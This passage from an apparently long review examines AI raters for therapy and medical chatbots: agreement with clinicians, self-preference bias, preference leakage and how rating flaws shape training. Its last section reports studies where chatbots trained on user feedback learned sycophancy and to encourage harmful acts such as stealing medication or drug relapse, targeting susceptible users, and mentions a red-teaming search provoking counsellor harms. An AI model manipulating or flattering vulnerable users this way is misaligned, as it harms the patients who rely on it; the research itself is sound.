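Agreement also varied greatly by question. The vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. In one conversation, a user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack by green shadows. Llama suggested putting up a protective barrier suited to the user's powers. A chatbot could give advice like this and still recommend a psychiatrist, so a reward for the recommendation alone would not penalize the more dangerous part of the reply.

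### Where AI raters match clinicians

AI raters agreed most closely with clinicians in an emergency medicine study, *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A simulated patient spent ten exchanges pressing a simulated doctor for something unnecessary, such as opioids for ordinary back pain. Three AI raters then voted on whether the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly or avoided the question.

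Two physicians classified 95 of the conversations. They agreed very closely with each other on whether the doctor gave in (kappa 0.94), and the AI vote agreed with them about as closely (kappa 0.96 and 0.94).

The AI raters did worse at judging the quality of a refusal. The two physicians considered 49.5% and 44.2% of the conversations appropriate refusals, compared with 55.8% for the AI vote. One physician found that the doctor had avoided the question in five conversations and the other found ten, while the AI vote found none. The raters and conversations were the same for both questions, so the difference in agreement must come from the questions themselves. It is harder to judge whether a vague answer counts as a refusal than whether a doctor orders a scan.

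Voting also made the problem worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified avoidance in about seven conversations, similar to the number the physicians identified, but GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4 Fast outvoted it each time.

A good result in *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. The paper tested assistants that answer health questions, book appointments and request prescriptions. Eight clinicians scored 75 conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety and the handling of urgent symptoms. Depending on the quality, the average of two AI raters was within one point of the clinicians' average in 79 to 93% of conversations. This was at least as good as the agreement between clinicians.

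Being within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale. In this test a 3 is a pass and a 2 is a fail, so two raters can count as agreeing even when one passes a conversation and the other fails it. The clinicians had also practised for three rounds, and after each round the researchers reviewed the clinicians' disagreements with the AI raters. Later disagreements led the researchers to change the scoring guide. These are sensible ways to develop a scoring guide, but the final agreement probably overstates how well the AI raters would match a clinician who hadn't taken part.

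Clinicians can be lenient too. In the practice rounds, they scored too high at first and then became too strict. When an AI rater and a clinician give different scores, the clinician's standard isn't necessarily better, especially if the clinician has just started using the scale.

Vatanparvar and colleagues also tried larger groups of AI raters, but the weaker models agreed poorly with clinicians and made the group less accurate. They settled on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are much newer than the raters in most of these studies. Some of the weaker results above may therefore reflect the limits of older models more than those of AI raters in general.

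### When a search depends on the rater

An AI rater that agrees with clinicians on an ordinary sample of conversations may agree with them less on conversations found by searching for a particular score. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to provoke seven kinds of harm from AI counsellors, such as blaming the patient or encouraging dependence. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, rates the harm from 1 to 5 and suggests how to make the next attempt more provocative. The search stops when a conversation scores 2 or higher, or after five rounds of revision.

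By this standard, the attacks succeeded against all eight counselling models, with overall success rates between 91.4% and 99.7%. Lee and colleagues report strong agreement between the AI rater and human annotators, but caution that AI raters may miss subtle clinical failures.

The search also makes false alarms more common. Suppose the rater wrongly flags one harmless conversation in ten. If the system makes five attempts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

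1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In practice, the errors are probably related, because each attempt builds on the last, so the true figure could be quite different. Many of the search's successes are surely real chatbot failures, but a rater that is right 90% of the time on a random sample can be wrong much more often about the conversations that end a search. Training has the same problem in reverse, because it favours whatever the rater scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

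### Real sessions with human therapists

Most of the studies so far used replies or conversations written by language models. Pillai and colleagues used recordings of hour-long, in-person sessions in which therapists treated people with serious mental illness, mostly involving psychosis. Between them, two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions on a 60-item scale, where each item is essentially a judgment of whether the therapist did the right thing. On the ten sessions that both rated, they agreed with a kappa of 0.71.

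The best AI rater, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, reached an agreement of 0.50 with clinicians. The researchers adopted a smaller Qwen model that reached 0.46, partly because it was less biased. Before correction, the Gemma model overstated how often therapists did the right thing by about 24 to 28 percentage points when it scored first and explained afterwards. The excess fell to between 8 and 12 points when the model had to find evidence in the transcript, score it and then revise the scores after criticism.

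The adopted Qwen setup agreed with the supervisors much less than they agreed with each other. Its ratings were still only about one point off on average, because those that were too high roughly cancelled out those that were too low. The average error alone would therefore make this rater look more accurate than it was.

These results are clearly below the human ceiling, which TherapyGym's rater roughly reached. Real speech may be part of the reason, but the sessions were also much longer, the scale was different, and the raters were small models that the researchers could run privately. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, which matters for some items. A test of how much real speech matters would need the same AI rater and the same clinicians to score real and simulated sessions of similar length.

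The Qwen rater did pick up some real differences. In a separate trial, one therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive conversation. Without being told which sessions were which, Qwen scored the CBT sessions higher on all five CBT skills, but the difference for guided discovery was small enough to be due to chance.

In another part of the study, three mental health experts compared AI-written feedback for therapists in pairs. They agreed only slightly on which was more actionable (an average kappa of 0.15) and about as often as chance would predict on which was clearer (−0.02). Two AI raters from different companies agreed with each other more, at 0.48 and 0.45. Both versions of the feedback were good, so there may have been no right answer. AI raters can also share preferences that clinicians don't, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

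### What makes a judgement easier

The table compares the kappas from three of these studies. Kappa depends partly on how common each answer is, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

| Source | Judgement | People with each other | AI with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Whether the doctor gave in | 0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether the doctor refused appropriately | 0.90 | 0.77–0.87 |
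| Reese and colleagues | Seven questions about replies to psychosis | 0.80 | 0.75 (best rater) |
| Pillai and colleagues | 60 items on real CBT sessions | 0.71 | 0.50 (best rater) |

AI raters tend to do best when the answer is an act that appears in the text, such as ordering a scan or recommending a psychiatrist. They do worse when the answer depends on what someone meant. In a small example from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), an AI rater labelled chatbots' responses in mental health scenarios with American teenagers. The rater matched an expert on 77% of 30 items, and in most of the disagreements the expert had inferred something beyond the literal meaning of the words. Much of a therapist's skill lies in making such inferences, such as recognising that a client who says she is "fine, really" may mean the opposite.

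Timing is similarly hard to judge, because a question that is helpful in the tenth minute can be intrusive in the first. In tests of PatientAct, people and GPT-5.4 disagreed about which simulated patient disclosed information at the most realistic pace.

The form of the question also seems to affect agreement. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of mental health chatbots in which AI raters hardly agreed with people, and they suspect that its ten-point scale and broad criteria were the cause. Their own questions were narrower and had yes-or-no answers, but those questions also covered only a single condition, so we can't tell how much the format helped.

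Splitting a long scale into smaller parts helps less reliably. When Pillai and colleagues had the models rate six items at a time instead of all 60, Qwen improved a lot, but the larger Gemma model got slightly worse or stayed about the same.

Agenda setting is an exception. It is an act, so it ought to be easy to spot, but the scores from TherapyGym's rater had a correlation of only 0.30 with the practitioners' scores. Perhaps a chat of ten turns rarely has a formal agenda, so the raters had to decide whether a casual "shall we look at that?" counted as one. Even a visible skill can need a definition of what it looks like in a short chat.

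### Choosing what to reward

A developer should first decide what the scores are for, because a rater can be good enough for comparing conversations but not for judging whether a chatbot is ready for release. For example, Claude's empathy scores could help pick the warmest of several chatbots, but the developer shouldn't use them to claim that that chatbot is as warm as clinicians would like.

It makes sense to start by rewarding acts that raters identify reliably, such as recommending help in a crisis. But a developer who rewards only these risks getting a chatbot that recommends help and sets homework but doesn't listen. TherapyGym's reward already has a gap like this because it leaves out guided discovery.

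Some harder judgements can be broken into parts that are easier to observe. To judge whether a reply embellishes a delusion, the rater could check whether it adds a detail that the patient hadn't mentioned, or gives advice that makes sense only if the delusion is true. For guided discovery, it could check whether the therapist asked the accountant what went through her mind before offering an explanation. Clinicians would have to confirm that these checks reflect good therapy. A model could also learn to ask such questions mechanically, so relying on a single check would be unwise.

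The clinicians who compared the Mistral replies barely agreed on which reply was better overall, but agreed somewhat more on which was safer. This suggests that overall preference is a poor reward. Some of the disagreement may be a legitimate difference in style, and a reward based on one rater's overall preference would push the chatbot towards that rater's style.

In the same study, GPT-5 was generally most accurate when the clinicians were nearly unanimous, so it may be safe to leave clear cases to an AI rater and reserve clinicians' time for the rest. But during training, nobody knows in advance which cases clinicians would find clear. Disagreement between several AI raters might identify the unclear ones, but a majority vote discards that information, as happened with the conversations in which Gemini noticed that the doctor was avoiding the question. It would be better to send such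 conversations to a clinician.

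## Do AI raters favour their own kind of answer?

GPT-5's judgments of the Mistral therapy model weren't independent, because that model had learned from GPT-5's preference labels. The judgments may still often have been fair.

Self-preference bias is an AI rater's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. A rater that prefers its own answers because they are better doesn't have this bias.

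In a hypothetical example, an AI rater compares 100 pairs of replies to patients, each with one reply from the rater's own model family and one from a different family. The rater picks its own family's reply in 60 pairs, and clinicians pick it in 52. If the clinicians are right, the rater picks its own family's replies 8 percentage points too often.

Suppose the rater picked its own family's reply in 44 of the 52 pairs where the clinicians did, and also in 16 of the 48 where they preferred the other. The excess is then the difference between two kinds of mistake:

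16 undeserved wins − 8 undeserved losses = 8

These mistakes could have causes other than favouritism. The rater may prefer long replies from anyone, and its family may write longer ones. It may also prefer whichever reply comes first, and its family's replies may have come first more often. The rater may be guessing when a pair is hard to judge, or the clinicians may have their own preferences. The uneven split could also be luck. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, 24 mistakes would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

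### From self-recognition to quality controls

Zheng and colleagues described AI raters' tendency to favour their own answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and called it self-enhancement bias. A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own text because they recognize it. Using news summaries, they found that the better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it favoured that text. But early tests often didn't check whether the favoured answers were better, so a strong model could look biased when it correctly preferred its own answers.

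*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were correct. Models were most likely to prefer their own wrong answers on questions where they had performed poorly.

Therapy has no answer key, so researchers need another standard of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other models, which they called gold judges. Their DBG score is a subtraction:

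DBG = how often the rater picks its own answer − how often the gold judges pick it

In the invented example, the clinicians take the place of the gold judges and the score is 8 points. In one of the real tests, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's answers more often, 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's choices don't show favouritism, even though Llama picked Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

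Larger models seemed fairer. The DBG score was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But differences of two or three points mean little, because the gold judges make mistakes too. When people compared 100 pairs of answers, their overall result was three points from the gold judges', but they agreed with the judges on only 74 of the pairs.

### How much is just guessing?

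If the smallest model can't tell good answers from bad ones, that would explain its very high score without any favouritism. It would pick its own answers about half the time, even though they usually lose.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rater that wrongly picks its own answer is favouring itself. They took the pairs in which the rater's own answer was worse and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. A rater that picks the replacement just as often isn't favouring itself. The invented rater wrongly picked its own family's reply in 16 of 48 pairs. If it would also have picked an equally weak reply from an unrelated family in 12 of those 16, self-preference could explain only the other four mistakes.

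The table shows what happened when they applied this test to answers and gold verdicts that Chen and colleagues had released.

| Size of Qwen2.5 rater (billions of parameters) | How often it picked its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

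The small models' apparent bias disappears, and the larger models favour themselves more. Some of that extra preference may be deserved, because a large model's losing answers are probably better than most losing answers. But Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with replacements only from similarly capable models and report that the findings held.

They reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The results varied widely. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. On news summaries, the task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries.

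### Some raters mark themselves down

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that some were biased towards their own answers and others against them. Two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equal. Each rater saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Its bias was the share of pairs in which it picked its own answer both times, minus the share in which it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

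LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for other models' answers, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. More capable models weren't reliably fairer, which contradicts the pattern in the DBG scores.

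The subtraction only partly removes general preferences for a style, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue, because the comparison figure averages over many models' answers. If most raters prefer LongCat's style, LongCat will prefer it too and will appear to favour itself. Yang and colleagues did not check how often the other 19 raters picked LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

A bias near zero can also be misleading. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.1 points, but it so rarely picked the same answer after the two were swapped that it was barely judging their content. On pairs with an obvious difference in quality, it was right 51% of the time.

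The studies agree more about which model families favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models rated answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with detailed scoring criteria. Gemma models tended to overrate other Gemma models, and the 4-billion-parameter version overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. Yang and colleagues likewise found that Gemma models favoured their own answers and that the larger Llama models didn't.

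The HealthBench result also shows that a rubric doesn't remove the bias. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias. This is another reason to reward therapy chatbots for acts that a rater can point to in the transcript.

### Recognition, familiar wording and labels

If raters favour text because they recognize it as their own, disguising it should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing superficial features such as word choice reduced harmful self-preference. But the bias came back when the researchers also neutralized the style. The rater could still tell the answers apart by the opinions in them.

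In therapy, those opinions would include ideas about how to treat someone. A rater that would have given the accountant advice may prefer a reply that gives advice, however the reply is worded.

AI raters may not need to recognise their own text to favour it. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that raters prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A rater can usually predict its own text easily, and presumably also text from closely related models.

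In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, which removed differences in wording from the test. The models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen each one. A simple classifier could identify the chooser from the choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

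Seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each rater, and excluded two raters that gave almost every set the same scores. They take this as evidence that familiarity is not an important cause. But the test had removed familiar wording, so the same result would be expected if wording were the cause. Individual raters also differed widely from the average, with some still scoring their own sets higher and others scoring them lower.

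Chae and colleagues then gave the raters a label for each set showing who had supposedly chosen it. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten raters both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. With research proposals instead of story elements, the same labels raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

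A developer could introduce this bias by accident, for instance by leaving model names in the transcripts. Methods in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own reply are harder to fix, because the prompt often has to identify the reply as the model's own.

### Preference leakage

A rater can also favour a model that has learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then acted as raters and compared the copies' answers to new questions.

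The leakage score measures how much a copy benefits when its teacher is the rater:

leakage = (wins from its teacher − wins from the other teacher) / (sum of the two)

If GPT-4o gives its own copy 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that copy 40%, the leakage score is 20%. The researchers averaged this score over the two copies in each comparison and found 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score can't detect a bias that both teachers share, so the last result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

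Leakage was lower when the rater and teacher models were less closely related. It was 8.9% when the two were close, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the rater came from an older series in the same family. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and no share was small enough to be safe. The smallest models trained on that text showed the most leakage, which is a concern for therapy, where many trained models are small.

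The training method mattered even more. When a copy learned from its teacher's preference labels through DPO instead of imitating the teacher's answers, leakage was only 5.2%. This setup is the closest match to GPT-5's role with the Mistral therapy model. Li and colleagues didn't test GRPO. In TherapyGym, Claude supplied the rewards and gave the trained model almost the same average score as the clinicians did, so any leakage there was probably small on average.

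The raters did about as well as guessing, or worse, at identifying answers from their own copies, although a simple classifier could tell the three copies apart 82% of the time. So the raters weren't knowingly rewarding their copies, and a rater can respond to inherited habits without recognising their source. Removing stylistic habits from the answers cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

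### When a medical model rates itself

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the physician Afrasyab (2026) tested whether AI notices when a patient hasn't said enough, a skill that matters in psychiatric intake. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations. A good answer would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, rather than give confident advice as if nothing were missing.

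Four models answered, and the same four then rated all 200 answers. The table shows how often each model's answers counted as overconfident.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only rater | Average of the other three providers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 was the second safest model by its own rating. When its ratings were left out, its measured rate of overconfidence doubled and it fell to third, close to last.

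GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient rater overall, so not all of that 16-point difference is self-preference. Allowing for this leniency reduces the gap to 11 points. The adjusted gap was also 11 points for Gemini, but 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

Afrasyab tested the overall pattern by trying all 24 ways of matching the four raters to the four models. The true matching showed the strongest favouritism, which gives a p-value of 1 in 24, or about 0.04, the smallest possible with this test. For GPT-5.5 alone, 50 conversations were too few to rule out chance.

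The study can't show whether the raters favour answers from their provider's models, because each rater judged answers from the same model as itself. To find out whether one OpenAI model can rate another fairly, a developer would need to test two different OpenAI models.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab also rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table compares the AI raters with each of the independent clinicians. The stricter of these two clinicians approved 52% of the answers and the more lenient one 70%.

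| AI rater or voting rule | Answers approved | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four approve | 82% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 70% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 62% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

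All four AI raters were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter than that clinician. The kappa between the two clinicians was just 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may have had different but defensible policies, with one wanting the model to ask questions first and the other accepting cautious advice in the meantime.

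No voting rule clearly matched the clinicians better than Grok alone. Requiring all four raters to approve an answer worked about as well as Grok for the stricter clinician, but not for the more lenient one, so the rule may have helped simply by being strict. Voting cancels errors only when raters make different ones, and these raters tended to be lenient about the same answers. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four approved. With only 50 answers, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

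The panel made the ranking of models more stable, and dropping any one rater left the order unchanged. A panel can therefore keep one model's self-preference from skewing a comparison and still approve too many unsafe answers.

The test has some flaws. The 50 answers came from 33 different shortened conversations. Afrasyab judged that 14 of these were still answerable, and seven were administrative or rewriting tasks for which uncertainty wasn't the right response. But among answers to clinical questions that did lack information, the AI raters were even more lenient.

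### Order, length and style

Many AI raters are sensitive to the order of the answers. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus each changed their verdict in more than 45% of cases. Such a rater might prefer the reply that asks the accountant what went through her mind when it comes first, but prefer the reply about the hot bath when the order is reversed. If a developer always put the newer model's reply first, the labels could show an improvement even if the replies were no better.

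Yang and colleagues list length as another known bias, in which raters score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. A warm paragraph that tells the accountant how understandable her feelings are, praises her for sharing them and offers three suggestions could score higher than a short question asked at the right moment. In the one direct test in therapy, making replies longer didn't raise the scores from TherapyGym's rater. This is reassuring, but that rater scored whole sessions against the CTRS, whereas a rater that only picks the better of two replies has no scoring guide to limit this bias.

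Style itself affects the ratings. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In therapy, a rater that gives higher scores to polished, balanced prose might mark down a therapist who says "Hang on, back up a second", even if the patient needs the interruption.

### Which remedies work?

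Showing each pair in both orders takes little effort and cancels a steady preference for one position. It does not correct for length, style or self-preference, and it can leave a developer with few usable labels. When Chen and colleagues counted every verdict that changed with the order as a tie, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a clear preference in only about 54% of pairs. It picked its own answer in 96.6% of those pairs, while the gold judges picked Haiku's answer in 88.0% of all pairs. The remaining gap may be due to self-preference, or to the pairs without ties being easier.

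Removing model names is just as cheap and prevents the labelling effect. Rewording the replies goes further but works less reliably. Li and colleagues tried it on human-labelled comparisons in which one of the two answers came from a model that had learned from GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often the rater wrongly favoured the related answer than wrongly rejected it:

error bias = undeserved wins / pairs it should lose − undeserved losses / pairs it should win

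For the rater in the invented example, this is 16/48 − 8/52, or 17.9 points. The real rater started at 17.8, and paraphrasing raised the figure to 18.7. Rewording is also riskier in therapy than in most tasks, because tone and brevity are part of what the rater should judge, and turning a hesitant question into a smooth paragraph changes the treatment.

Asking the rater to reason step by step has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, and Li and colleagues saw a small improvement, to 15.6. Under the stricter test by Roytburg and colleagues, it helped some raters but made Qwen models more biased.

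Yang and colleagues had more success by having the rater pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and then taking the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while bias in the other three fell by less than 20% on average. A therapy version would need different criteria, because judging depth and clarity could easily favour long, validating replies, and none of the five covers whether the reply came at the right time.

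Another option is to use a rater from a model family that was not used to write the replies or the training data. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, and Afrasyab's results suggest that it can change which model looks safest. However, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that the bias may persist because different families are trained on overlapping text. If most of them have learned to favour advice and reassurance, an outside rater will too, and training will pass that preference on to the therapy chatbot.

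Statistical corrections based on agreement between raters have the same weakness. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust each rater's verdicts towards the consensus of ten raters. Before the correction, raters scored their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other raters did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the correction may reinforce it. It may also make an unusually accurate rater slightly worse. In Afrasyab's study, for instance, a correction like this could have moved Grok's verdicts towards those of the more lenient majority.

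Contextual calibration was the most effective correction that Li and colleagues tried. It estimates the rater's bias from a separate set of examples and then adjusts the rater's scores. This cut the error bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. For a therapy rater, the examples should include cases where AI raters and clinicians disagree, such as a choice between a brief question and a long reassurance, because an adjustment based on ordinary chatbot answers might not work for those cases.

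## What does a model learn from a flawed rater or patient?

An AI rater's errors affect training when they favour some conversations with a patient over others. Even a small error of this kind can teach the model a bad habit, whereas a larger error that applies equally to every conversation has no effect.

### How a rating error becomes a habit

Suppose the four conversations with the accountant deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, as in the earlier example. The therapist lectures her in the first, mostly reassures her in the second and third, and asks what went through her mind in the fourth. The table shows the rewards under fair rating and under three kinds of error. The numbers in brackets are the advantages, which determine how strongly GRPO reinforces each conversation or, if negative, discourages it.

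| | Lecture | Reassurance | Reassurance | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair rating | 0.2 (−1.2) | 0.4 (−0.4) | 0.5 (0) | 0.9 (1.6) |
| 0.1 too high for all | 0.3 (−1.2) | 0.5 (−0.4) | 0.6 (0) | 1.0 (1.6) |
| 0.3 too high for reassurance | 0.2 (−1.7) | 0.7 (0.2) | 0.8 (0.6) | 0.9 (0.9) |
| 0.3 too high for all, with a maximum of 1 | 0.5 (−1.4) | 0.7 (−0.3) | 0.8 (0.3) | 1.0 (1.4) |

Adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, but a bonus only for reassurance puts both reassuring conversations above the average, so training makes reassurance more common. Training still reinforces the good question, but about 40% less strongly.

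In the last row, the fourth conversation would score 1.2, but the scale stops at 1. Capping the score lowers the average enough that one of the reassuring conversations scores above it.

A simulated patient can have the same effect even if the rater is fair. Suppose the patient cheers up at any reassurance and agrees to whatever homework the therapist suggests. Reassuring conversations will then contain more collaboration and homework, so a fair rater will score them higher.

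Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a general condition for when training makes a trait more common. Their example is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealized model of training, as long as the training is light, the change is approximately:

change in the trait's share ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

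p is the share of responses that have the trait before training, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Under fair rating, the accountant's two reassuring conversations average 0.45 and the other two average 0.55, so reassurance becomes rarer. The bonus raises the reassuring conversations' average to 0.75, so reassurance becomes more common.

The factor p × (1 − p) is tiny when a trait is rare and largest when half of all responses have it. A bad trait can therefore go unnoticed early in training and then spread quickly. With heavier training, a trait can also spread even if its average reward is lower, because a few responses with the trait receive extremely high rewards.

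Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

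AI feedback based on explicit rules could avoid the biases of human raters, but the formula works the same way whether the bias comes from a person or an AI model.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy and travel booking (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal, and the chatbot writes a single reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 of these user messages, with notes on each user's history and character.

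A small Llama model estimated how each user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if the user had clicked thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the top-rated replies more probable and the bottom-rated ones less probable, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. The method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback companies get from users.

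At first, almost all the advice from the trained model, another copy of the same Llama, was safe. When every simulated user wanted encouragement, it began encouraging harmful behaviour within a few cycles. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks for permission to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls her plan clever and tells her how to do it without anyone noticing.

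Real patients would rarely all reward such replies, so the researchers mixed susceptible users with others who preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

The researchers then took a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible and showed it two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to stay awake at work. Only the character traits in the notes differed. The model told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as heavily dependent on the chatbot, and suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to alternatives.

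The researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the rating prompts. In the overspending cases, for example, they told the Llama model that a susceptible user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", while other users wanted it to tell them not to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some patients reward harmful advice, but not how many patients do.

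Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback isn't representative, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. This seems fair, since some people do want approval for a bad decision, and they usually rate the conversation before living with the consequences. We don't know whether they make up 2% of a therapy chatbot's users, or whether a real company's data would identify them as clearly as these notes did.

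The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognize, but the model could also use less obvious clues. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour when that was the only difference. When the opening messages contained no clue, it relied on what users said next, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

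Adding more ordinary patients wouldn't necessarily prevent this. GRPO scores each conversation against others with the same patient, so conversations with a susceptible patient would still reinforce the harmful reply, however many others were added.

The source of the reward probably matters more. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The same is true of an AI rater that applies one scale to every patient, as TherapyGym's does. If each simulated patient supplies its own satisfaction score, the model can learn a different trick for each kind of patient.

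Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour clearly beyond the level seen with one or two steps. The main therapy result concerns single replies and may not carry over to whole sessions.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing existing collections of good and bad answers to risky requests into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when this safety data made up 75% of the total.

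They then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. For the screening, they tried a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm score. Another version used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the remaining borderline ones to encourage harmful behaviour. A reply that is slightly too understanding about a relapse may pass the filter, and if such replies keep earning the highest ratings, training can make the model even more lenient.

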